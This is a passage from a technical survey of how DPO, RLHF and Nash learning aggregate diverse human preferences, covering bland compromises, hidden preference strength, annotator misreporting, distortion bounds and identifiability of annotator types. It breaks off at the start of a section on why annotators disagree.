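The response DPO produces most often can be a good compromise even when it is nobody's favourite. If we remove type C from the summary example and make medium worth 3 to each of the other two types, medium beats each rival 61% of the time, and at β = 0.1 DPO produces it 98% of the time. Both types would prefer a different response, but each gets an average reward of about 3, compared with 2 if the policy alternated between short and long.

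It can also find a bad one. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and three equally common types love horror, romance and science fiction respectively. Each type gives its own genre a reward of 12 and the other two 0. Everyone gives a bland story with no genre a reward of 2. When the bland story is compared with a horror story, the horror fans almost always choose horror, but the other two types choose the bland story 88% of the time. Overall, the bland story wins 58.7% of these comparisons, and the same holds for the other genres.

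At β = 0.1, the DPO policy writes the bland story 92% of the time, and each type gets an average reward of 2.2. If the policy instead picked one of the three genres at random, each type would average 4. Every type would be better off, which we can conclude without comparing rewards between people. The random policy would also stay closer to the reference policy. No type shares the DPO policy's probabilities or its ranking of the stories, and no type likes the bland story best.

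*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the underlying tendency as favouring options that many people find acceptable over options that some people strongly support. Whether the result is a sensible compromise or a bland one depends on how much more people like their favourites than the option everyone tolerates. Pooled choices reveal little about that difference.

### Strong preferences that pooled labels hide

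With only two responses, disagreement about intensity can reverse the order of the fitted rewards. Suppose that 30% of annotators prefer the first response by a margin of 6, while 70% prefer the second by a margin of 1. The average margin is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 in favour of the first. The pool's choice rate for the first response is

$$0.3\,\sigma(6)+0.7\,\sigma(-1)=0.3\times 0.998+0.7\times 0.269\approx 0.488$$

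The fitted margin is therefore about −0.05, in favour of the second response. At β = 0.1, the DPO policy gives the first response 38% of the time, whereas a policy trained on the average reward would give it more than 99.99% of the time. The DPO policy's ranking and favourite match the majority's, but the minority loses more than the majority gains.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this kind of loss with a hypothetical assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company that makes it asks customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but low-income students may miss the information that would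 let them afford college.

If 80% of the customers are from high-income families and everyone answers in their own interest, the odds against mentioning the grant are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, DPO raises these odds to about a million to one. Omitting the grant lowers average reward only if the information is worth more than four times as much to a low-income student as its absence is to a high-income one, which seems likely here.

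The example combines two problems. The customers do not represent all students, which a better sample could fix. But low-income students would be a minority even in a representative sample, and their choices would still not show how much the information matters to them.

### Why an annotator might misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that, because of the link to the Borda count, annotators can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, just as voters in a Borda election can.

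Suppose that annotators compare a detailed answer, a brief one and an evasive one. 55% rank them in that order, and 45% rank brief first, then detailed, then evasive. If everyone follows their ranking honestly and without error, the evasive answer never wins a comparison and disappears from the output. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the detailed answer 88% of the time and the brief one 12%.

Now suppose the minority lies about one pair, choosing the evasive answer over the detailed one. The detailed answer's win rate drops from 77.5% to 55%, while the brief answer's stays at 72.5%. The policy then gives the brief answer 99.5% of the time. The lie works because the detailed answer's fitted reward depends on all its comparisons, including those with an answer that nobody wants.

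If the majority retaliates by choosing the evasive answer over the brief one, the policy gives the detailed answer about 75% of the time, the brief one 5%, and the evasive one, which everyone likes least, 20%.

These calculations assume that people know roughly how others will answer and how the training works. Paid annotators who never use the model have little reason to do any of this, but customers rating a product they rely on, as in the college example, have more.

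A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies such procedures for models that choose between two options at a time, assuming that everyone's utility is a linear function of known features. It proves that holding a separate vote on each choice is strategyproof if the vote counts only which option each person prefers, not by how much. Picking one participant at random and following that person's preferences is also strategyproof, because honesty gives the person picked what they want and nobody else's report has any effect. In the two-camp example, DPO at β = 1 has the same result as this random pick.

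Both procedures combine reports without considering how strongly people feel. That information would have helped the low-income students, but a procedure that asked people how strong their preferences were and acted on the answers would reward exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe work by Kleine Buening and others on annotators who manipulate their comparisons in RLHF. That group proposes fitting a separate model to each annotator's data and using the median of the fits, which is approximately strategyproof.

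### How much average utility any method must lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how large such losses can get. They describe the single reward function that RLHF fits as the utility of a "mythical" user, who best explains everyone's choices but need not resemble anyone. They examine how well a policy that pleases this user serves real users on average.

Utility here means reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice sharpness κ is the log-odds of choosing a perfect response over a worthless one. An annotator with rewards from 0 to 4 and a κ of 1, such as type A in the summary example, corresponds to one with utilities from 0 to 1 and a κ of 4. If $U(\pi)$ is the average utility of a policy over all users, then the distortion of a training method is

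$$\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi'}U(\pi')}{U(\pi_{\text{learned}})}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 would mean that it can lose half of the achievable average utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable. In their construction, a small share $p$ of users gives one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others a small utility ε. They choose $p$ so that the two groups' choices cancel exactly:

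$$p\,\big(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12\big)=(1-p)\,\big(\sigma(\kappa\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\big)$$

Every comparison then splits evenly. If each annotator supplies only one comparison, the dataset is a series of fair coin flips, and no method can find the special response except by luck, which becomes negligible when there are many responses. The special response has an average utility of $p$ and the others have $(1-p)\varepsilon$. As ε approaches zero, the ratio between them approaches

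$$\frac{\kappa/4}{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}\;=\;\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about κ/2 when κ is large. The ratio compares the slope of the logistic curve at zero with its average slope between 0 and κ, so it measures how much the curve flattens. If choice probabilities grew in proportion to utility differences, the ratio would be 1 and nothing would be lost.

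If each annotator makes two or more comparisons, a method could in principle detect the special response from patterns within each person's answers. The bound still applies to any method that rarely outputs a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. DPO is one such method, and it has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

### What DPO can lose

When β is very small, the reference policy no longer matters and DPO always outputs the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then strictly greater than the unavoidable factor and at most its square. For large κ, the distortion is at least about κ, twice the unavoidable factor. Their formulas give the following values.

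| Perfect response beats worthless one | κ | Unavoidable | DPO, at least | DPO, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% of the time | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 | 11.97 |

Gölz and colleagues consider an error rate of 1% plausible and describe 2.34 as quite reasonable for a worst case. The simple population in the 30/70 example comes close to the unavoidable factor. If each annotator gives their less preferred response a utility of zero, the ratio of average utilities is 1.8 to 0.7, or 2.57, compared with an unavoidable factor of 3.01 for the corresponding κ of 6.

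Much larger losses are possible when the policy must stay near the reference. Gölz and colleagues model this requirement as a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty. They show that the two are equivalent, because a policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence. DPO's distortion, measured against the best policy within the same limit, can grow exponentially with κ.

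The proof uses three responses, a, b and c. A large majority gives c a utility of 1, a a utility of 1/κ and b a utility of 0. A tiny minority, whose share shrinks like $e^{-\kappa}$, gives b a utility of 1 and the others 0. Three things then combine:

- Almost all comparisons in the data involve c, which usually wins. The minority is just large enough for b to beat c slightly more often than a does, so b receives a higher implicit reward than a.
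- The reference policy almost never produces c and is evenly split between a and b. The KL limit is too tight to make c common, but it lets the policy move freely between a and b.
- DPO therefore puts nearly all its probability on b, although a has a much higher average utility.

With κ = 10, the minority makes up 0.045% of users. Response b beats c in 0.050% of comparisons and a beats c in 0.035%, so b gets the higher reward. But a's average utility is 0.1, about 220 times b's 0.00045. Direct comparisons between a and b would rank them correctly, since a wins 73% of them, but DPO fits that pair poorly because it is so rare in the data.

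This proves that no bound proportional to κ, or to its square, can hold for DPO with a KL limit, but it is a weaker warning about ordinary training. At κ = 4.6, the same construction gives a ratio of only about 2.2, which is less than DPO's distortion without any KL limit. At κ = 10, an annotator would choose a worthless response over a perfect one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and c would have to be more than 3,000 times as common in the data as a or b.

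The construction also depends on data that consist almost entirely of a response the reference policy hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the responses in the data come from the reference policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* cites a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao whose subtitle, "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", suggests a less negative conclusion.

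However, if the developer chooses pairs so that the two responses are not drawn independently, DPO's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any κ.

### Why Nash learning reaches the optimum

Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2024) treats training as a game between two policies instead of assigning rewards to responses. Each policy produces a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a random annotator prefers its response. The goal is the equilibrium of this game, a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. Without a KL limit, the equilibrium is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

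If one response wins a majority vote against every other, the equilibrium policy always produces it. Sometimes no such response exists, because a majority prefers response 1 to response 2, another majority prefers 2 to 3, and a third majority prefers 3 to 1. The equilibrium policy then chooses randomly among the responses in the cycle.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is exactly the unavoidable factor, with or without a KL limit and whatever pairs the data contain, as long as every pair appears. The proof is short. Let $\ell=(\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12)/\kappa$ be the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and κ. The slope at zero is 1/4. Because the curve flattens on both sides of zero, the rate at which the population prefers $x$ to $y$ satisfies

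$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\kappa\Big(\tfrac14\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\Big)$$

Now let $x$ come from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility inside the KL limit. The Nash policy wins at least half of the time against any permitted rival, including this one, so the left side is at least zero on average. The right side must then be at least zero too, which gives

$$\frac{U(\pi_{\text{best}})}{U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})}\;\le\;\frac{1}{4\ell}$$

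and this is the unavoidable factor. The corresponding proof for DPO has to use the inequality twice. DPO's favourite has a high win rate against the responses in the data, but it need not beat the best policy head to head. The argument has to go through the average response in the data, and it pays the factor at each step.

The same difference explains the example with a, b and c. Nash learning compares the policies that the KL limit permits and chooses a, because a beats b 73% of the time. However, that rate must be estimated from the data. If c is 3,000 times as common as a or b, fewer than one comparison in four million is between a and b, so the guarantee requires an enormous dataset.

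Nash learning also improves on DPO in the previous section's example with three responses. Response 2 has the highest average reward, but DPO prefers response 1. Nash learning without a KL limit would choose response 2 because it narrowly wins a majority vote against each of the others.

Despite its optimal guarantee, Nash learning does not solve the problems of hidden intensity or bland compromises. In the 30/70 example, it would always give the majority's response. It would also always choose the medium summary when type C is present and always write the bland story, which wins 58.7% of comparisons with each genre. In the two-camp example, it would never give the casual reply, whereas DPO at β = 1 gives it 30% of the time.

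### Worst cases and typical losses

Distortion is the largest ratio over all possible populations, so it does not measure how much a typical population loses. The ratio can also be large when the difference in utility is small. In the construction behind the unavoidable factor, with κ = 4.6 and ε = 0.01, the special response has an average utility of 0.023 and the others have 0.010. Choosing one of the others instead lowers average utility by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone's utility for every response were 0.5 higher, their choices would be the same, but the ratio would fall from 2.34 to 1.03.

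The loss is smaller when people broadly agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a bound that depends on how far the best shared policy falls short of giving each person their own favourite. At κ = 4.6, Nash learning loses at most 1.34 times this shortfall, so a shortfall of at most 0.05 means a loss of at most 0.07.

Brodkey and colleagues also measured the ratio using people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and calculated utility from held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, switching to the best single policy for the worst-served group would have raised that group's utility by only 28%. Their own method, which serves groups differently, reduced that possible gain to 8%. However, rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended text, and the simulated choices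 followed the Bradley-Terry model by design.

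## Mathematical results: what comparison data can reveal about hidden types

A developer who wants to serve several annotator types, or at least maximise their average reward, needs to know whether more pooled labels would help. A quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. In general, neither the types nor the average reward is identifiable from pooled labels, but adding a little information to each record can recover much of what is missing.

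### Two opposite camps

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short counterexample. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length and formality, and that the weights vary from person to person. Suppose half of the annotators have a list of weights $v$ and the other half have $-v$, so that each half dislikes whatever the other half likes. If two responses differ in reward by $\Delta$ for the first half, the pool chooses the better of them (by that half's standards) at the rate

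$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\Delta)=\tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-\Delta)=1-\sigma(\Delta)$. Every pair splits evenly on every prompt, whatever $v$ is. A population fiercely divided over length therefore produces the same labels as one divided over formality, or one in which everybody is indifferent. No training method could tell the three apart from these labels.

The average reward is zero for every response in all three populations, so ruling out recovery of the average requires an argument other than this example.

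### Why pooled labels cannot rank responses by average reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two responses, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the other response is worth 3 to half of the annotators and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. If annotators always choose the response worth more to them, both populations split evenly. Any deterministic training method therefore gets the same data from both and learns the same ranking, which must disagree with the average values in at least one population.

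Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model make mistakes, and how often they make them gives some information about how much they care. In this example, they would choose the contested response 61% of the time in one population and 39% in the other. However, after a small change to the previous section's 30/70 example, two populations with opposite average preferences again produce the same data. If 31.7% of annotators prefer response 1 by a margin of 6 and the rest prefer response 2 by a margin of 1, annotators choose each response half the time, although the average margin is 1.22 in favour of response 1. Swapping the two responses also gives an even split, but with an average margin of 1.22 in favour of response 2.

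The possible error in the ranking grows with the maximum strength of annotators' preferences. If no annotator's margin exceeds 2 and the labels split evenly, the average margin must lie between −0.13 and 0.13. If margins can reach 6, the range is −1.47 to 1.47. Pooled labels are therefore a reasonable guide to the average margin when all annotators have mild preferences.

Shirali and colleagues extend a result by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang from the Bradley-Terry model to any continuous model of choice. Their proof starts with an arbitrary population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a factor γ, and then adds indifferent annotators until the original ones make up a share 1/γ of the total. The average reward stays the same, but the choice probabilities approach 50/50 as γ grows.

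Suppose everyone originally prefers response 1 by a margin of 1. With γ = 100, 1% of annotators have a margin of 100 and the rest have a margin of 0, so annotators choose response 1 about 50.5% of the time. With γ = 10,000, the rate is 50.005%, and a developer would need roughly 400 million labels to distinguish it from an even split. No fixed number of labels is enough for every population with the same average reward. In the limit as γ grows, the data fit every ranking equally well, so no method can reliably do better than guessing.

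Shirali and colleagues also consider the variance of the reward gap across annotators, which would be enough to correct DPO approximately. They prove that no estimator that minimises a sum of losses over individual records, as most training methods do, can recover this variance from pooled labels. With unlimited data, such a sum depends on the annotators only through the pool's choice rates.

These proofs allow any pattern of rewards. The feature model of Chidambaram and colleagues is more restrictive, and under it pooled labels reveal more. Let $d$ be the difference in features between two responses. When $d$ is small, the pool's choice rate is

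$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\sigma(v\cdot d)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_v[v\cdot d]-\tfrac1{48}\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[(v\cdot d)^3\big]+\dots$$

The second term contains the average weights, so choices between nearly identical responses would identify the average reward. That experiment is impractical, because such choices are close to coin flips and nobody has a complete list of the features that make people prefer one text to another. Only odd powers of $v$ appear, so there is no variance term, which is why the comparisons cannot reveal opposite camps.

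### One choice among three responses

Opposite camps become visible when each person picks a favourite from three responses. Take a short, a medium and a long summary, with length coded as −1, 0 and 1. Half of the annotators put a weight of $v$ on length and half put $-v$ on it. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks each response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. Both camps then pick the medium summary at the same rate:

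$$\frac{1}{1+e^{v}+e^{-v}}$$

Annotators choose the medium summary 33% of the time if everyone is indifferent to length, 24% if $v$ is 1, 12% if $v$ is 2 and 2% if $v$ is 4. When they compare only two summaries at a time, all these populations split evenly. People who care about length in either direction tend not to choose the medium summary, so its share shows how much they care, even though each person answers only once.

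Chidambaram and colleagues connect this observation to a 2012 theorem in econometrics by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. The theorem concerns the random-coefficients logit model, which economists use for consumers with different tastes, and it shows that the full distribution of weights is identifiable from one choice per person. It has four conditions:

- Each person chooses among at least three options.
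- The options' features vary continuously in every direction around zero, so that the data can separate the effects of different features.
- People's weights are independent of the features they see.
- The distribution of weights does not have very heavy tails. Formally, its moments (the averages of powers of the weights) must satisfy the Carleman condition, which ensures that they determine the distribution. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.

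The same kind of expansion as before shows why a third option makes a difference. The logistic curve is symmetric around one half, the rate at which people choose between two equal options, so even powers of the weights cancel. With three equal options the starting rate is one third, where the curve is not symmetric. If one response has a reward of $u$ and the other two have rewards of zero, the pool chooses it at a rate of

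$$\tfrac13+\tfrac29\,\mathbb{E}[u]+\tfrac1{27}\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]+\dots$$

and the last term shown reveals the spread of preferences.

The independence condition would hold if prompts and responses were randomly assigned to paid annotators, but it probably would not hold for data from a chatbot's own users, since what people ask depends on who they are. The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues list more general rewards as an open problem. The theorem does not give the number of people needed. In the summary example, it is easy to distinguish $v=1$ from indifference, because this only requires detecting a change from 33% to 24%. Estimating the exact shape of a distribution over many features could take far more data.

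### Several comparisons from the same person

Ordinary two-way comparisons can also identify a person's weights, without three-way choices, if the developer knows which labels came from that person. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal $v\cdot d$, which gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $v$. Chidambaram and colleagues note that enough equations with sufficiently varied $d$ have a unique solution.

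Each person must make at least as many comparisons as the reward has features. A reward with 4,000 features would require 4,000 varied comparisons per person, even if every choice probability were known exactly. In practice, each label is only one random draw from that probability, so many more comparisons are needed. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore consider this approach unrealistic for rich reward models.

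They also describe binary comparisons as insufficient whenever each person supplies a finite number of them. Their proof covers only one comparison per person, and the broader statement is wrong. Two linked comparisons are enough to expose the opposite camps. Suppose each annotator chooses between a long and a short summary for two different posts, and the camps have margins of 2 and −2. An annotator picks the long summary both times with probability

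$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(2)^2+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-2)^2\approx 0.395$$

compared with 0.25 if everyone is indifferent. Each post on its own still gives an even split.

In the feature model, this reasoning applies beyond one example. For two comparisons with feature differences $d$ and $d'$, the joint choice rate contains the term $\frac{1}{16}\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot d)(v\cdot d')]$, which gives the variances and covariances of the weights. Later terms give the higher even moments, and single labels give the odd ones. So if the conditions of the 2012 theorem hold for both comparisons, and a person's two answers are independent given their weights, two linked binary labels per person identify the whole distribution of weights. Learning which preferences exist in the population therefore doesn't require many labels from each person, though learning a particular individual's preferences still does.

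### A DPO loss corrected for variance

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to find the missing variance term in the expansion of the pool's choice rate around the average reward. This is a more modest goal, and it does not require a list of features or a count of types.

Their data consist of pairs of comparisons by the same person. They train an auxiliary model $J$ to predict the probability that this person chooses a given response in both comparisons. Then they ask it about the same comparison twice. Let $p_u=\sigma(\Delta_u)$ be the rate at which type $u$ chooses response 1 over response 2. The model provides two numbers:

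- $J_1=\mathbb{E}_u[p_u^2]$, the chance that someone chooses response 1 both times
- $J_2=\mathbb{E}_u[p_u(1-p_u)]$, the chance that they choose response 1 and then response 2

These add up to $\mathbb{E}_u[p_u]$, the pool's ordinary choice rate, so the variance of the choice rates is $J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap $\bar\Delta$ converts it into an approximate variance of the reward gaps:

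$$V=\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

The average gap is unknown, but it is what the policy should learn, so Shirali and colleagues substitute the policy's own implicit reward gap $h$. Where DPO predicts a choice rate of $\sigma(h)$, the corrected loss predicts

$$\sigma(h)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Training then maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices as usual.

Suppose two equally common types have margins of 2 and −1, so the average margin is 0.5. The pool chooses response 1 in 57.5% of comparisons, and DPO fits a margin of 0.30. The smallest positive margin at which the corrected formula matches the pool's rate is 0.51, almost equal to the true average.

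The correction fails for the earlier example with margins of 4 and −1, where the pool's rate is 62.5%. The corrected prediction peaks at 58.2%, when the margin is about 1, so no positive margin matches the data. The method also requires the auxiliary model to be accurate for a repeated comparison, but the training data may contain only pairs of different comparisons.

### Asking the same person twice

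Asking the same people a question repeatedly measures persistent disagreement directly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, define it for a single pair of responses. They code a choice of response 1 as +1 and a choice of response 2 as −1, and let $m$ be the average answer a person would give if asked many times. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of $m$ across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same $m$, even if each person's answers vary, and 1 if half the people always choose response 1 and the other half always choose response 2.

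In a population of two equal camps with margins of 2 and −2, each annotator picks their favourite 88.1% of the time. Two annotators disagree half the time, as in any population that splits evenly. An annotator who answers the same question twice gives different answers only when exactly one answer goes against their preference, which happens with probability 2 × 0.881 × 0.119, or 21%. The gap between the two disagreement rates is 29 percentage points.

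Saravanan and colleagues prove that this gap is always half the persistent disagreement. If $p$ is a person's rate of choosing response 1 and $\bar p$ is its average, then

$$\underbrace{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{different people}}-\underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{same person}}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where the last step holds because $m=2p-1$ has four times the variance of $p$. In the example, τ is 0.58. The result needs no Bradley-Terry model and no assumption about the number of types.

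It does require a person's two answers to be independent, given their stable tendencies. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would inflate the estimate of persistent disagreement. Suppose everyone is indifferent, but 40% of annotators remember and repeat their first answer. The same person then disagrees with themselves 30% of the time instead of 50%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.4 when the true value is 0. A delay between the two questions, or a second question that is similar but not identical, should reduce this error.

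Even perfect repeats do not determine the average reward. For example, in a second population, 40% prefer response 1 by a margin of 3.36 and 60% prefer response 2 by a margin of 1.46. As with the camps above, choices split evenly, and an annotator asked twice gives different answers 21% of the time. But the average margin is 0.47 in favor of response 1, compared with 0 for the camps. Two answers per person reveal the mean and variance of the choice rates, while the average reward also depends on finer details of their distribution.

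### Letting people abstain

Repeated answers from the same annotator can distinguish a population split into two camps from one without stable differences, but not people who waver from people who have no preference and answer only because they must. An option to abstain can distinguish these last two groups. The table shows how the populations compare if everyone who has no preference uses that option.

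| Population | Choose response 1 | Two people disagree | Same person disagrees when asked twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps, margins of 2 and −2 | 50% | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Two camps, margins of 5 and −5 | 50% | 50% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues also work out exactly which mixes of annotators could produce an uneven split in pooled binary labels. They assume that people without a preference choose at random if the form does not let them abstain. If 70% of labels favour response 1, up to 60% of the answers could come from people with no preference, with the other 40% all sincerely favouring response 1. The split could also come entirely from stable camps of 70% and 30%, with nobody wanting to abstain, in which case τ would be 0.84. Many combinations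 in between fit the same labels. Repeats identify τ and an abstention option identifies the share without a preference, so a developer needs both to learn both quantities.

The random-choice assumption is the most favourable one for binary labels. If people with no preference tend to pick whichever response they see first, for instance, the labels also misstate the balance among those who do have a preference. An abstention can mean a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare the responses, and separating these would take more than one abstention button. Saravanan and colleagues stress that persistent disagreement may reflect different readings of the instructions as well as different values.

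A simulation tested these ideas on three kinds of questions. The first kind had little persistent disagreement and few abstentions, so a developer might treat the labels as noise. The second had much persistent disagreement, so a developer might personalise, and the third had many abstentions, so a developer might ask for clarification. All three kinds had the same pooled choice rates, and a rule that used only 512 anonymous labels per question did little better than chance at telling them apart. Classification became reliable with the addition of up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with an abstention option.

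The formal guarantee requires much more data than the simulation, about 9,000 repeated pairs for 95% confidence on one question with the same values, because the bound has to cover the worst case. Even the simulation needs far more repeated pairs than preference datasets contain, so in practice a developer would collect repeats and abstentions for a small sample of questions.

### Response times

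People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average reward from anonymous annotators who make only one choice each.

The analysis relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with a steady drift equal to their reward gap Δ towards the response they prefer. The person chooses response 1 when the evidence reaches a threshold $b$ and response 2 when it reaches $-b$. If we ignore the time taken, the probability of choosing response 1 is $\sigma(2b\Delta)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a choice sharpness κ of $2b$.

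Response times provide the missing information about how strongly annotators prefer a response. In the earlier example, 31.7% of annotators preferred response 1 by 6 and the rest preferred response 2 by 1, so their choices split evenly. With κ = 1, the model predicts that the annotators with the larger margin take on average 36% as long to decide as the others. The fast answers therefore mostly favour response 1 and the slow ones mostly favour response 2. This pattern is reversed in the mirror-image population, so a developer who records response times can distinguish the two populations.

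Echenique and colleagues derive a weight $w_b(t)$ for each response time $t$, which is large for very fast answers and close to zero for slow ones. If $z$ is +1 or −1 according to the choice, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z\,w_b(t)\mid \Delta\big]=\Delta$$

for every Δ. One person's value of $z\,w_b(t)$ is a very noisy estimate of their reward gap, but it is correct on average, so the mean over many people converges to the average gap. The method never needs to know who has which preference. The threshold $b$ must also come from the data, and Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses, whose frequency depends mainly on how far the evidence has to travel. They prove that the combined method still converges to the right answer. In the terms of the previous section, the unavoidable distortion of choice data falls to 1 in the limit.

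However, the method requires everyone to share the same threshold. A cautious person may take a long time to decide despite having a strong preference, and the method then wrongly infers a weak one. The measured time also includes reading time, which may account for most of it when responses are long. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

They also tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They fitted each person's preferences separately, averaged the results, and then tried to recover the direction of that average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the estimate based on response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The ordinary Bradley-Terry estimate levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small because the ordinary method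 already did well. Judging two sums of money is also much quicker than judging two essays, and the usual preference datasets for language models do not record response times.

### When every type labels every pair

Suppose a developer knows all the types and can have one annotator of each type label every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO then needs only a small change to learn the policy with the highest average reward, under the usual KL penalty. They assume that the types are equally common and that each type's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

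Their consensus loss uses only the pairs on which all $n$ types agree. Given that they agree, the probability that they all chose response 1 is

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)+\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big)=\sigma(n\bar\Delta)$$

The first equality holds because $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$, so multiplying probabilities adds up the reward gaps. The loss on a unanimous record is therefore

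$$-\log\sigma\big(n\,[\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

and it is zero on all other records. This is the DPO loss with the implicit reward gap multiplied by the number of types. It is consistent, meaning that the learned policy converges to the right one as the data grow.

Two types with margins of 4 and −1 both choose response 1 on 26.4% of occasions and both choose response 2 on 1.3%. The ratio is about 20 to 1, or $e^3$, which gives a total margin of 3 and the correct average of 1.5. DPO on pooled labels fits a margin of 0.51.

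However, 72% of the records go unused in this example, and that share rises quickly with the number of types. If five of ten types have a margin of 2 and the other five have a margin of −2, all ten agree on about one record in 39,000.

The estimate from the surviving records also depends on how often annotators choose against their own preferences, because types with opposite preferences can agree only when someone does so. The Bradley-Terry model therefore has to describe those rates accurately. If annotators in the two-type example click at random 5% of the time and otherwise follow the model, the consensus loss converges to an average margin of 1.09 instead of 1.5.

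Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent loss in a certain class can use disagreements. The class includes any loss that sums one term per record, where the term depends on the types' answers and on the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give the two responses.

The proof uses the slope of the loss on each pattern of answers, meaning how fast that loss changes as the policy's reward gap changes. At the true average gap, these slopes must average to zero whatever the types' rewards are. Shirali and colleagues first choose rewards so extreme that every type but one is predictable, with some always choosing response 1 and others always choosing response 2. Only two patterns of answers can then occur, and the zero-average condition fixes the ratio between their slopes. Next they leave two types unpredictable, which allows four patterns. Combining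 the ratios shows that the slopes can average to zero for all rewards only if every slope is zero. A term with zero slope has no effect on training, so the loss effectively discards the record. The argument needs at least four types because it uses two unpredictable types, at least one that always chooses response 1, and at least one that always chooses response 2.

The theorem applies only to methods that train the policy directly on the records, so the disagreements can still be useful. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons before running DPO. This method uses every label and is consistent if each reward model is accurate, but the developer has to train and store a model for every type.

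## Evidence from human annotators: how much they disagree and why

The theory in the previous sections assumes stable differences between annotators. We cannot tell why annotators disagree just by counting how often they choose opposite responses, because people also contradict themselves.

### How often annotators split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that keep each annotator's answer. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, either calling the pair a tie or preferring one response slightly or significantly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to preferences by counting a one-point difference between the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

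A pair counts as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% and 15% of pairs respectively, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. The HelpSteer2 figures include high-disagreement pairs that the dataset's creators had left out of the original release.

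These rates do not establish persistent disagreement, because ordinary inconsistency could produce a rate as high as MultiPref's. Suppose all annotators share one reward function and the two responses in each pair differ in reward by 2. Each annotator then picks the better response 88% of the time, and four annotators still split on 40% of pairs. This calculation ignores ties.

### What divides them

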